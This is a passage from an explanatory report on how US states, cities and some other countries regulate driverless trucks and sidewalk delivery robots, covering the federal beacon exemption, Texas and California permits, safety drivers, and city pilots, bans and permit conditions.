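- Companies must report every year, and within five days of certain crashes in which the beacons were on or should have been.

OOIDA had also complained that the evidence didn't cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. Cruz reports that FMCSA still found the earlier studies and test data sufficient when combined with the new conditions. Those conditions address several faults of the 2023 application, including the vague design and the risk of a single power failure. The limit on where trucks may operate addresses part of the curve problem, if companies validating a road consider how far a following driver can see. The missing comparison with an unmarked truck is harder to excuse, because Aurora's method needed eight minutes for each test condition and a third round with no device would have added about an hour.

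Cruz notes that the exemption doesn't extend to standard trucks, although Aurora had suggested that the agency consider including them. Human drivers therefore still have to get out and place triangles, even though FMCSA counted keeping people out of traffic as an advantage of beacons. A beacon gives approaching motorists the same warning whoever was driving the truck, so if beacons are as safe as triangles on automated trucks, they should be about as safe on ordinary ones.

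### Inspecting the truck and its load

The waiver required companies to comply with all the other federal trucking regulations, many of which also assign duties to a driver. Under those regulations, a trucking company must make sure its drivers carry them out, so FMCSA can hold the company responsible even when the cab is empty. The company still has to find someone who can physically do the work.

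Before a trip, a driver must be satisfied that the truck's equipment, such as its brakes, tires, lights and steering, is in good order. If the truck is driverless, terminal staff have to make these checks. Government inspectors also stop some trucks along the way, and an ordinary roadside inspection needs a driver to hand over documents, press the brake pedal and work the lights.

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of enforcement officials and industry representatives from the United States, Canada and Mexico, announced a different system for driverless trucks in 2022. Under its enhanced inspection programme, trucking company employees who have taken a 40-hour course and passed an exam inspect each truck before it leaves and at set intervals during the trip. A truck with any defect has to stay until someone repairs it. This is stricter than an ordinary roadside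 inspection, after which a truck with minor faults can usually carry on.

The truck then signals to inspection stations that it has passed inspection and that its ADS is working, so it can drive by without stopping. Officers would stop it only for an immediate hazard or after a crash. In most respects this looks like an improvement, since every truck gets a thorough check, not just the few an officer chooses. But the inspectors work for the company that wants the truck to leave on time. CVSA is also not a government body, so its programme is binding only where a state or FMCSA requires it.

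A driver also notices signs of trouble between inspections, like the smell of hot brakes or a strip of rubber coming off a tire. Sensors can detect some of these faults, perhaps earlier than a driver would. But FMCSA has not finished its general rule for automated trucks, so for now developers largely decide which faults a truck should be able to detect.

Cargo checks are harder to handle without a driver. A driver must make sure the cargo is secure before leaving, check it again within the first 50 miles, and then re-examine it at least every 150 miles or three hours. That means two stops on the roughly 240-mile trip between Dallas and Houston. The checks don't apply to a sealed trailer that the driver has orders not to open, or to one packed in a way that makes inspection impracticable. A driverless truck can therefore pull a sealed trailer without anyone looking inside on the way. An open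 flatbed carrying chained-down machinery would need staff along the route or another exemption.

### Police, crashes and blocked lanes

State law governs most dealings with the police, and states have mainly relied on written plans. Texas, for example, requires a company that wants to run driverless commercial vehicles to explain to the state's public safety department how emergency crews can reach its staff, tell whether the ADS is engaged, and move or tow the vehicle safely. California requires a similar plan. Since July 2026 the state has also required an emergency telephone line and a device on the vehicle through which officers can talk to company staff. If officials tell a company to keep its vehicles away from an emergency, it must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes.

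CVSA's programme also requires that a truck be able to respond when an officer tries to pull it over. This is fairly easy to specify and test. Hand signals at a crash scene are harder, because an officer may wave traffic across a median or onto the wrong side of the road and expect a driver to understand. An officer who stops a truck for a violation also has no driver to ticket, but that is more a question of liability than of roadside work.

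Firefighters often want to know what is in the trailer. Company staff can read them the shipping papers over the phone, if somebody answers quickly. The ban on hazardous materials keeps driverless trucks from carrying the loads for which a delay would be most dangerous.

After a crash, drivers normally have to stop, identify themselves and help anyone who is hurt. Texas applies these duties to "the automated motor vehicle" or any human operator it has. A company can meet some of them by calling an ambulance, and an automated truck may well report a serious crash faster than a dazed driver could, but the truck can't press on a wound or pull someone out of a burning car. In 2019, Florida instead exempted fully autonomous vehicles from the duty to give information and aid, as long as the owner promptly reports the crash or the vehicle can alert the police itself.

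Florida's version better reflects what an empty vehicle can do, but it drops the physical help without requiring anything in its place. This may not matter much on a busy interstate, where other people will stop, but on an empty road at night the truck driver might have been the only person there to help.

The driver's duty to exchange details after a crash is much easier to replace. Interstate trucks already carry the company's name and federal registration number on both sides of the cab, and the company can supply its insurance details afterwards. This works only if the company knows about the crash. If a truck scrapes a parked car without detecting it, no one will leave a note, and the car's owner may never find out whose truck it was.

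In Texas, a driver whose vehicle still runs after a minor crash on a city freeway has to move it out of the main lanes. An automated truck with a damaged sensor may not be safe to restart, even if its engine and wheels are fine. In that case, the company has to send a technician, a driver or a tow truck. The waiver set no deadline for getting someone there. It required only that the beacons keep flashing until the truck moved again or someone recovered it, and that wait could take hours on a remote stretch of interstate.

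## Who may send a truck onto the road with nobody in the cab?

FMCSA's beacon exemption removed one federal obstacle to running trucks with empty cabs, but a company must also meet the requirements of each state on its route. Texas lets a company start once it has certified its own trucks. California requires a million miles of testing first, and it issued its first permits for heavy trucks only in August 2026.

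### Texas

In 2017 Texas passed a law that allowed automated vehicles on its roads with no human inside and required no permit. A vehicle needed insurance, registration and a recording device, and its automated driving system had to comply with federal law and be capable of obeying traffic rules. Cities and state agencies could not add their own requirements. Aurora launched its driverless service under this law in April 2025.

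Later that year, the Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires a company to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before its vehicles carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. The statute defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who controls at least part of the driving, so a truck whose only occupant is an observer needs authorisation too. The requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

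To apply, a company states that its vehicles meet the old conditions and can also reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. It certifies that it has given the state's public safety department the response plan for emergency crews. The DMV must approve any complete application. The DMV does not ask for test results or a minimum number of miles, so the company does not have to show an examiner that its trucks can drive, as a teenager applying for a Texas driving licence must. The authorisation is free and never expires.

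The permit still has some value because police can check whether a truck has one, and the state can now revoke it. Running trucks commercially without a permit is a criminal offence, and each day counts as a separate offence.

Taking it away is slow, however. If a company fails to keep its paperwork up to date, the DMV can suspend the authorisation immediately. It has no such power over dangerous driving. For that, the department must first determine that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The procedure then runs as follows:

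1. The DMV sends the company its evidence and a reasonable period to fix the problem.
2. If the company certifies that it has fixed the problem and explains how, the authorisation stays in place.
3. If it doesn't, the DMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke or restrict. The company has ten days to request a review, and the DMV has ten days to complete it.
4. Only then does the decision take effect. The company can ask for a hearing, and if the state fails to hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorisation back.

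Suppose a software update makes a company's trucks slow to recognise stopped traffic. Police could stop individual trucks and NHTSA could press for a recall, but the Texas DMV could not issue an emergency order. Apart from the rule on paperwork, the statute makes this procedure the department's only way to restrict an authorised vehicle. That protects companies from hasty decisions, but it leaves other road users at risk while the procedure runs.

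When the ADS is driving, Texas law also drops any commercial vehicle rule that "by its nature reasonably applies only to a human driver". This removes rules on medical fitness. It is less clear whether it removes a duty like checking the cargo, which the law gives to a driver but which protects the people behind the truck.

### California

California banned automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from its roads for about a decade, even as it let robotaxis operate. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the end of that ban on April 28. A company must now test its heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver at the wheel, and then for another 500,000 miles without a driver, before it can apply to deploy them commercially.

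At least 200,000 of the million test miles must be driven in California, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A company can therefore do much of its testing in Texas, where the roads are straighter and no one requires a safety driver.

A million miles is enough to expose common faults, but not to estimate the risk of a fatal crash reliably. Large trucks in the United States are involved in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A system with ten times that rate would still have a better than four-in-five chance of driving a million miles without a fatal crash.

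The "safety case" may therefore matter more than the mileage. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe. It must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV can bring in outside experts to assess it. Covington contrasts this with the voluntary safety self-assessments that NHTSA has invited for nearly a decade, which companies have tended to fill with general descriptions. California officials can reject a safety case, and they must be satisfied that the ADS poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define that term. The outcome will depend heavily on how well the DMV's staff and advisers can judge a company's evidence.

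Once the trucks are running, company staff must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and remote staff must meet licensing and training standards. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Heavy trucks must stop at the highway patrol's weigh stations, so California doesn't offer the bypass that CVSA designed for trucks inspected before departure.

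California also requires a company to get a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including a different level of automation or new days of operation, and each change may require more miles and documents. Texas only asks for updated paperwork within 30 days. California's rule makes it harder for a company to get approval for one kind of driving and then gradually move into another, but it could also delay useful changes.

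If something goes wrong, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, keep its vehicles off the road in certain weather, or revoke its permit. An official who suspects that a company's trucks malfunction in heavy rain might hesitate to shut the company down but could reasonably keep the trucks parked until the rain stops. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

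Some of these rules may be vulnerable in court because federal law might override them. California requires a voice link for emergency crews and a visible sign that the ADS is engaged. Covington notes that both are design requirements, which are traditionally a federal matter.

The first permits went to Aurora and Kodiak, and neither allows a company to send out a truck with an empty cab. CCJ's *Kodiak gets autonomous permit for California testing* (2026) dates Kodiak's to August 13. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks may use roads with speed limits of 25 mph or lower only on a direct route between destinations, according to The Next Web's *California’s first self-driving trucks are on the road*.

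### The Teamsters' lawsuit and the next governor

Teamsters California, a union body that represents truck drivers and other workers, sued the DMV on August 5. Its main argument is procedural. California agencies must prepare a detailed economic assessment for any regulation with costs or benefits of at least $50 million in its first year. The DMV estimated a cost of $5.8 million and skipped the assessment. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million and total costs, including indirect ones, of almost $576 million.

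Much of the union's figure appears to be money that companies would spend on trucks, buildings and staff in California. This spending still counts toward the threshold, which includes benefits as well as costs, even though supporters of the rules would call it a benefit. The union also disputes the DMV's position that the rules would eliminate no jobs, claiming in its complaint that more than 200,000 drivers could lose their jobs in the long run. The effect in the first year is a separate question, because every autonomous heavy truck on the road then has a safety driver.

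The Teamsters (2026) also argue that the DMV failed to consider the danger to motorists from heavy trucks still being tested. They want the court to set the regulations aside. No court had done so when the DMV issued the permits later that month. Even if the union wins its argument about the economic assessment, the DMV could carry one out and adopt the same rules again.

The election may therefore matter more than the lawsuit. By March, driverless trucks had become a "political litmus test" in the governor's race (DiFeliciantonio, *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks*, 2026). Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the truck rules if elected, and he won in November (Trageser, *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race*, 2026). He takes office in January 2027. Repealing the rules would probably require new rulemaking, but he could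 slow driverless permits well before that because the DMV has so much discretion over them. So Aurora and Kodiak are starting a million miles of testing without knowing whether the final permit will exist when they finish.

### Should the law require a person in the cab?

California's legislature has twice passed bills to keep a human in heavy automated trucks. The first, AB 316, would have required a trained operator behind the wheel of any automated vehicle over 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023 because, he said, existing law was sufficient. KQED reported that he pointed to a 2012 law that already lets the state regulate automated vehicles. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, a year later, according to Lockridge (2024) in *California Autonomous Truck Ban Vetoed by Governor*.

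The Teamsters (2023) insisted that AB 316 was not a ban, since the trucks could still drive themselves. Opponents of the bill called it a ban in effect, because a company that must pay someone to sit in every truck has much less reason to automate. Farrah (2023), who headed the industry's trade association, argued that driverless trucks would relieve strained supply chains. Companies also say the trucks will save lives and ease a shortage of drivers.

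An observer would not cancel all of the savings. Federal rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a long rest, but Aurora told Overdrive that its observers don't have to follow that limit because the software does the driving (*Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*, 2026). A 1,000-mile route takes more than 15 hours at 65 mph, so a truck with an observer can finish it well before a truck with a single driver. A law that made the observer an operator, as AB 316 would have done, might make the limit apply again.

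The jobs argument for a law requiring a person in every truck is straightforward, because fewer people would lose their work. The safety argument is more difficult because it depends on what that person can do.

The obvious reason to keep a person in the cab is so that they can take over in an emergency. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Both sides of the debate over requiring a person in the cab can use this case, because it shows that a person can supply protection the software lacks, but that putting someone in the seat doesn't guarantee it.

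Attention probably gets harder to maintain as the system gets better. Someone who hasn't needed to touch the wheel for months has little reason to expect trouble at any given moment. At 65 mph, a truck covers nearly 480 feet in the five seconds this person might take to look up, understand the problem and act.

But even an observer who has slept through the whole trip can wake up and do the roadside work once the truck has stopped. Aurora seems to see some value in this, since it sometimes sends a roadside specialist along on longer routes. This supports having someone aboard or nearby, but it is a weak reason to keep them behind the wheel.

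A safety driver makes the most sense while a system is new and its faults are unknown, and California already requires one at that stage. To justify a permanent requirement, supporters would need to show that safety drivers still prevent a meaningful number of crashes after that stage. Neither they nor the industry has offered much evidence either way.

### Aurora's observer

For a year, Aurora put a person in the driver's seat of its driverless trucks in Texas, although the state did not require one. When the company launched its service between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, the driver's seat was empty and an observer rode in the back on some trips. Less than three weeks later, the observer moved to the front.

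Paccar, which makes the trucks, asked for someone in the driver's seat "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", Aurora's chief executive wrote on the company's website in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025). Aurora was confident that safety did not require this, but agreed to respect its long-standing partner's wishes.

The observer's role is not entirely clear. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle and that the software would still handle everything, including pulling over. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. If the worry was that a prototype part might fail, someone within reach of the brake could be a real safeguard. But moving the observer a few feet forward would have done little more than reassure people if the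 observer was never supposed to touch the controls.

Aurora eventually got around the problem by buying tractors from another manufacturer, International Motors, and having Roush Industries fit them with Aurora's equipment. The company presented these trucks in July 2026 as needing no human in the cab, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). A specialist sometimes rides in the back but has no duty to monitor the driving. If nobody is aboard and a tire blows, Aurora sends someone to the truck.

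Paccar did not change its position after Aurora's announcement. Six days later, its chief executive, Preston Feight, told investors, "We have no plans to take the driver out at this point in time." Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026) notes an exception for Paccar's Peterbilt trucks, which run with nobody inside on private roads in the oil fields of Texas and New Mexico. Mogg's *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak, another Paccar partner, aims to start a highway service between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026 with no one supervising from the cab. If Kodiak uses Paccar's trucks for this service, it will need Paccar to change its position or accept being overruled.

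In Texas, the decision to put a person back in the cab came from a supplier. Paccar knew its own parts better than the state did, and it presumably had a reputation to protect, so its caution may well have been justified. But a private request comes with no published evidence, and people driving beside the trucks never learned which parts were in doubt. A manufacturer's influence also lasts only as long as the developer needs its trucks. Aurora could leave because it found another supplier, but switching suppliers would not have freed it from a state safety requirement.

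### The federal strategy

A national rule could settle much of this, but the federal government has not written one. The Transportation Department's September 2026 strategy, which covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030, is non-binding guidance, as Fischer points out. It does not change the states' powers or give trucks blanket permission to operate nationwide.

The most important item for trucks is the general rule that FMCSA has been working on for years. The agency plans to propose how its regulations on operating, inspecting, repairing and maintaining trucks should apply to automated ones, according to Lockridge (2026) in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*. The Department of Transportation is also developing a framework for how emergency crews should handle automated trucks. Its hazardous materials agency has asked for views on letting automated vehicles carry dangerous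 goods, which the beacon exemption currently rules out.

FMCSA granted that exemption a month after the strategy came out. However, the wider rules were still in preparation in late October, when *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described the department's plans.

Until Congress or the department goes further, a driverless truck's permission can end at a state line. Aurora already offers a route from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which passes through New Mexico. If it extended that route to Los Angeles under its present permit, it would have to put a safety driver in the truck at the California border. Secretary Duffy's proposed pilot programme could override such state rules. In exchange, under the same letter's proposals, companies would have to run formal safety management systems (set procedures for finding and reducing risks) and take part in national data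 sharing, according to Holland & Knight. That would be a reasonable trade only if the federal requirements protected the public as well as the state rules they replaced. A safety management system describes how a company handles risk, so even a well-organised one doesn't guarantee that a truck will drive safely.

### Germany and Britain

Germany has had a national law for Level 4 vehicles, including trucks, since July 2021. Once the authorities have approved a vehicle and its operating area, the owner registers it and must then check it every day before it sets out and inspect it fully every 90 days. The law also requires a "technical supervisor", a qualified person who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but who doesn't have to sit in the cab or watch continuously. Germany has replaced the driver with a named human role, whereas Texas requires only a support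 specialist whom emergency crews can reach. Truck makers have been slow to use the full German procedure. MAN, for instance, drove an automated truck on the autobahn in April 2024 under a testing permit, with a safety driver aboard, and was aiming for series production around 2030.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a truck with an empty cab will need vehicle authorisation and a licensed operator. The Act also sets a goal that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which American federal law still lacks. Officials still have to turn this goal into principles and tests they can apply to a particular truck. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward a permit scheme for pilot services without a driver, but only for vehicles that carry passengers, so haulage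 companies have to wait for the full system. Until then they can run trials on public roads if a safety driver, in the truck or at a distance, is ready to take control.

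## Why do some cities license sidewalk delivery robots and others ban them?

A delivery robot company may need permission from a city, or even from the alderman for a few neighbourhoods, whereas a trucking company needs it from each state on its route. State law explains part of the difference between cities, because some legislatures decided whether to allow the robots before any city council could. Where councils were free to choose, crash figures had surprisingly little influence. Councils worried more about blocked sidewalks and about robots that had arrived before anyone agreed to have them.

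Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics are involved in most of the recent disputes. The journalist Ainsley Harris told Connecticut Public (2026) that Coco was talking about putting 10,000 robots on sidewalks and that Serve had already built 2,000.

### Robots with the rights of pedestrians

Motor vehicles generally may not use sidewalks, so delivery robots had no clear legal right to be there. State legislatures gave them one by defining a "personal delivery device" with most of the rights and duties of a pedestrian. The robot may then use sidewalks and crosswalks, and turning drivers must give way to it as they would to a pedestrian. Virginia passed the first such law in 2017. *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots* (Wessling, 2021) reports that 21 states had legalised the robots in some form by the end of 2021.

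Delivery robots have almost the same legal status as pedestrians. Florida, for example, gives them a pedestrian's rights but requires them to yield to pedestrians and not interfere with them unreasonably. The early state statutes are mostly similar, but differ in how much they let cities decide.

| | Virginia (2017) | Florida (2017) | Texas (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight when empty | Up to 50 pounds | Under 80 pounds | No limit |
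| Top speed on sidewalks | 10 mph | 10 mph | 10 mph |
| Human monitoring | A person must monitor the robot, at least remotely, and be able to take over | The operator must actively control or monitor the robot | A human must support and supervise the robot remotely |
| What a city may do | Set stricter limits or keep robots out | Adopt rules for safe operation | Adopt rules that are consistent with the state law |

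Florida and Texas also require at least $100,000 of liability insurance, which would not go far after a serious injury.

These laws were first written for robots resembling a picnic cooler on wheels, but the weight and speed limits soon rose. In 2020 Virginia allowed heavier robots and let them use roads at up to 25 mph where there is no sidewalk. That same year Pennsylvania legalised robots of up to 550 pounds, heavier than most motorcycles, and allowed them to travel on sidewalks at up to 12 mph, about four times walking speed.

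When a state law overrides local rules, lawyers call it preemption. In Texas, a city's outright ban on the robots would probably conflict with the state law that permits them. Florida leaves local governments more room to regulate. *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) reported in November that the county was considering speed limits and restrictions on idling and on where robots may go. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as pedestrians* describes how state laws permitting the robots caused friction with cities like Pittsburgh, which feared accidents on the sidewalks the state had opened to them.

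California had no statute of this kind when San Francisco took up the question in 2017, so its cities could set their own rules. *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (2024), a study in *Urban Geography*, found that these cities had tried banning the robots, permitting them and collaborating with the companies.

### San Francisco

Norman Yee, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed in May 2017 to ban all deliveries by autonomous vehicles. The start-up Marble had recently begun using robots to deliver restaurant orders in two neighbourhoods. Darrow (2017), in *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb*, reported fears that the robots would obstruct children, elderly people and people with disabilities. They travelled at 3 to 4 mph with staff close by, and it was unclear whether any had hit anyone.

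Yee settled for a permit system, which the supervisors approved that December. Skift (2017) reported a limit of nine robots citywide at any time and a top speed of 3 mph. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' ordinance allows sidewalk robots only "for the limited purposes of testing for research and development." A company could therefore test a delivery robot but not run a delivery business with it. Wessling reasonably describes the result as a ban on most sidewalks.

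The permit conditions listed by San Francisco Public Works are even tighter. Permit holders may test robots only in districts zoned for production, design and repair, which are largely industrial, and never on the streets where the city records the most serious traffic injuries. A human operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot throughout.

That last condition keeps a person near the robot. An attendant 30 feet away can pull it off a curb ramp, apologise to the person it blocked and describe what happened. But a company that pays someone to walk behind each robot has little reason to use the robot, because that person could deliver the food.

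San Francisco issued its first permit in 2019 to Postmates, whose robot business later became Serve. The program was still open in January 2025, when the city revised its application form. Under San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025), an applicant could still request at most three robots.

### Toronto

Toronto banned sidewalk delivery robots after Ontario proposed a ten-year pilot to allow them. Under the pilot, robots could use sidewalks at up to 10 km/h (about 6 mph), provided they yielded to pedestrians and had lights, brakes, an audible signal, insurance and the operator's contact details. The city's Accessibility Advisory Committee asked for a ban instead. Councillor Kristyn Wong-Tam supported the ban, calling the pilot "yet another dangerous hazard in the public realm" for people with low mobility or low vision, children and older residents.

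The council approved the ban in December 2021. As Wessling describes it, the ban covered any machine that is automated or remotely controlled, carries no passengers, and does not run on muscle power. These machines could not use sidewalks or bike paths, and the fine was $150.

The ban most affected Tiny Mile, whose small pink robots had been delivering food in Toronto since September 2020. People miles away drove the robots by remote control, so Toronto was not objecting to poor self-driving software. The ban covered the robots even though they had human drivers, who were too far away to lift them out of the way.

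Tiny Mile withdrew its robots before the vote, saying it wanted time to work with the city and disabled people on its safety features. In 2025 Ontario approved a Toronto trial of small driverless delivery vehicles made by Magna, a car-parts company, but those vehicles drive on the road, not the sidewalk.

### Chicago

Chicago chose to test delivery robots through a pilot program, which Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed in July 2022 and the city council passed that year. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) describes a plan that requires operators to have a permit and keep their robots within set zones. The city said it wanted to find out whether robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

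The city used an existing permit, the emerging business permit, which is for businesses that fit no ordinary licence. The city code reserves it for a business that "presents potential risks to the public health, safety and welfare". These permits last two years and are supposed to be non-renewable. Coco started in December 2024, and by the following May its permit was about to expire. McDevitt (2025), in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, describes an ordinance that would give the company two more years and let its robots carry advertising. Officials defended the extension as extra time to test whether the business was viable.

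Serve arrived in Chicago in September 2025 with a delivery area covering 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Josh Robertson, who lives in Lincoln Park, liked seeing the robots until his family had to step aside for one. He started a petition, which had about 3,700 signatures by March 2026, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). It asks the city to pause the programme, rather than ban the robots, until the city has published data on safety and accessibility, held a hearing on jobs and written clear rules.

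Coco and Serve then asked to expand across the 1st Ward, which includes Wicker Park and Logan Square. Alderman Daniel La Spata held an online meeting on February 2 and surveyed residents. Nearly 83 percent of the roughly 500 respondents strongly disagreed with the expansion, according to Briefly's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. La Spata refused the expansion but, despite the headline, did not ban existing service. Coco kept its small service area on the east side of the ward.

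A Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents, so only around one in a hundred answered the survey, and people who dislike the robots were probably more likely to respond. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the whole ward thinks, but better evidence that few residents supported the companies strongly enough to respond.

The opposition has not stopped the programme elsewhere. In March 2026, a Coco robot and a Serve robot each smashed a bus shelter. At the end of August, several Coco robots blocked a sidewalk as they left their station to start the day. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports the company's explanation that an error had made them all reroute at once. Human couriers also get in people's way, but large groups of them rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

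In December Serve extended its service to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council votes to continue it.

### Glendale and its neighbours

On March 31, 2026, the city council of Glendale, in Los Angeles County, voted to have staff prepare a moratorium on delivery robots for it to consider. Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City* described this as a vote to "bring back" a moratorium, but Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reported that the council had approved one by three votes to two. A month later, ABC7's *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* reported that the moratorium had still not passed. Serve nevertheless said it was moving robots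 to other parts of Los Angeles in the meantime.

Surprise seems to have been the main reason for Glendale's moratorium vote. Serve launched there in January 2025, when the city had no ordinance on delivery robots. More than a year later, some councillors still didn't know how many robots there were or who ran them. "I don't know how we got to this point," said Vartan Gharpetian, who voted for the moratorium. CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom* reports that Serve said it works with cities before launching, but acknowledged that Glendale's leaders had somehow been caught off guard.

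By July the majority had changed its mind, and the council voted three to two for a pilot programme instead of a moratorium, Butcher reports in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. Gharpetian and Ardy Kassakhian, who had become mayor, voted against it. Staff had proposed a one-year trial in a limited part of the city, with up to 25 robots for each of the two operators. The majority preferred a citywide pilot, partly so that every business could take part, and asked staff to draft detailed rules.

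On August 10, nearby Culver City approved its own one-year pilot. Three council members voted for it and two recused themselves, according to the city's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026).

In October 2026, as London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham also began trials, Living Streets, a charity that campaigns for pedestrians, called for a UK-wide ban. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the charity cited a YouGov poll in support.

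### What a permit asks for

Boston has taken a cautious approach to allowing delivery robots, inviting companies to apply for small trials. The City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* lists standards they should meet, most of which cover some part of a human courier's job.

| Boston's standard | What it replaces |
|---|---|
| No more than 12 robots at first, with gradual increases if the trial goes safely | No job of the courier's; it limits how many people a fault can affect |
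| About 5 mph on sidewalks, and no more than 150 pounds with cargo | Sharing the risk: a courier who runs into someone may be hurt too |
| Only between 5 a.m. and midnight; no trips in snow emergencies or during parades; extra care near schools and senior housing | Driving: a courier can see that a street is too crowded or icy |
| The company can lock robots down and remove them | Taking over after a failure, and working at the roadside |
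| Insurance for injuries and damage | Being punishable, but only in part |
| Rules on what data the robots collect | Witnessing events |

Speed and weight limits are probably the most dependable of these, because they work even when the software fails. A robot at Boston's limits has about 60 percent of the kinetic energy of a 170-pound person jogging at 6 mph. A robot at Pennsylvania's limits has at least 21 times as much energy as one at Boston's. Energy is only a rough guide to injury, since a jogger is softer than a robot and will usually try to swerve.

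Removal is harder to get right. Locking a robot in place is sensible if it behaves dangerously, but if it has stopped on a curb ramp, somebody has to go and move it. Boston's standard sets no deadline for doing so. In Los Angeles, LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* define "dwelling" as being inactive or idling for up to an hour. A robot that sits beside a wall for an hour matters little, but an hour is a long time for someone who needs the ramp. A permit could set a response time that is much shorter for ramps and crosswalks than for other places.

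Boston's list doesn't mention identification, but Florida's statute requires every robot to have a plate with its own number and the operator's name and contact details. Human couriers didn't need such a rule because a pedestrian can speak to one who is in the way. The plate works less well for a blind person, who may not know it is there, and it helps only if the operator answers. Los Angeles has connected the robots to its 311 line for city services, according to Glendale councillor Alek Bartrosouf, who wants his city to do the same. Residents can then complain without working out which company to call.

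Insurance can compensate someone for a broken wrist, but it doesn't punish anyone. A careless human courier could lose a job or face a charge, while a robot company can treat its premium as a cost of doing business. However, a city that can withdraw the company's permit has more leverage than most insurers.

Some data rules are meant to give cities information about the robots, and others to protect the privacy of passersby. San Francisco's supervisors decided in 2019 that companies testing new technology in public space should have to share data with public agencies, and Chicago gets monthly reports from both of its operators. But cameras that could show how a collision happened also film passersby. Boston asks companies not to collect information that identifies residents. *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (Martin-Straw, 2026) reports that Culver City's clerk said the city's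 agreement with operators would strongly emphasize restricting what they collect and who gets it.

Cities also see their own uses for the robots' data. In June 2026 the Los Angeles council told its engineers to look into using it to help manage city property, according to the City of Los Angeles' *Adopted Budget Recommendation* (2026). This could help the city find broken pavement, but it would also give the city a reason to want more filming.

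### Who has to step aside

The strongest argument against the robots is accessibility. Most people can step off the curb to get around a robot on a narrow sidewalk, but a person in a wheelchair may have to go back to the last ramp. A person with a white cane may not know what the obstacle is or which way it will move.

A two-foot-wide robot that stops on a five-foot sidewalk leaves three feet, the minimum clear width in federal accessibility standards. If a lamp post or café sign is at the same spot, a wheelchair can't get through.

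Critics of delivery robots object to them blocking people's way as well as hitting them. On collisions, operators reply that their robots travel at walking pace and slow down near people. Ara Najarian, then Glendale's mayor, made the same point when he said the robots stop for pedestrians and are "not knocking down disabled people". But a robot that stops whenever someone comes close will sometimes block that person's way, where a courier would move aside. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh, described being stuck in the road as the lights changed because a delivery robot had stopped on the curb ramp in front of her.

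A broken robot can't even do what its software intends. One Glendale councillor had seen one with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp.

Tiny Mile argued that delivery robots could improve the lives of people with disabilities, some of whom find it hard to go out for food or medicine. This is a real benefit, but human couriers already provide much of it, so robots would add to it only if they were cheaper or more widely available. The robots may also block ramps for people who aren't receiving the deliveries.

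The companies' main argument is that robots replace car trips. Jonas Pierce of Coco told Culver City's council that the company's founders saw no point in sending a two-ton car less than a mile to deliver one burrito, as Martin-Straw reports. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, asked people who want no robots whether they would be happy for the burrito to come by car. If a robot does keep a car off the road, pedestrians gain some safety, because a car can kill someone much more easily than a 150-pound robot can.

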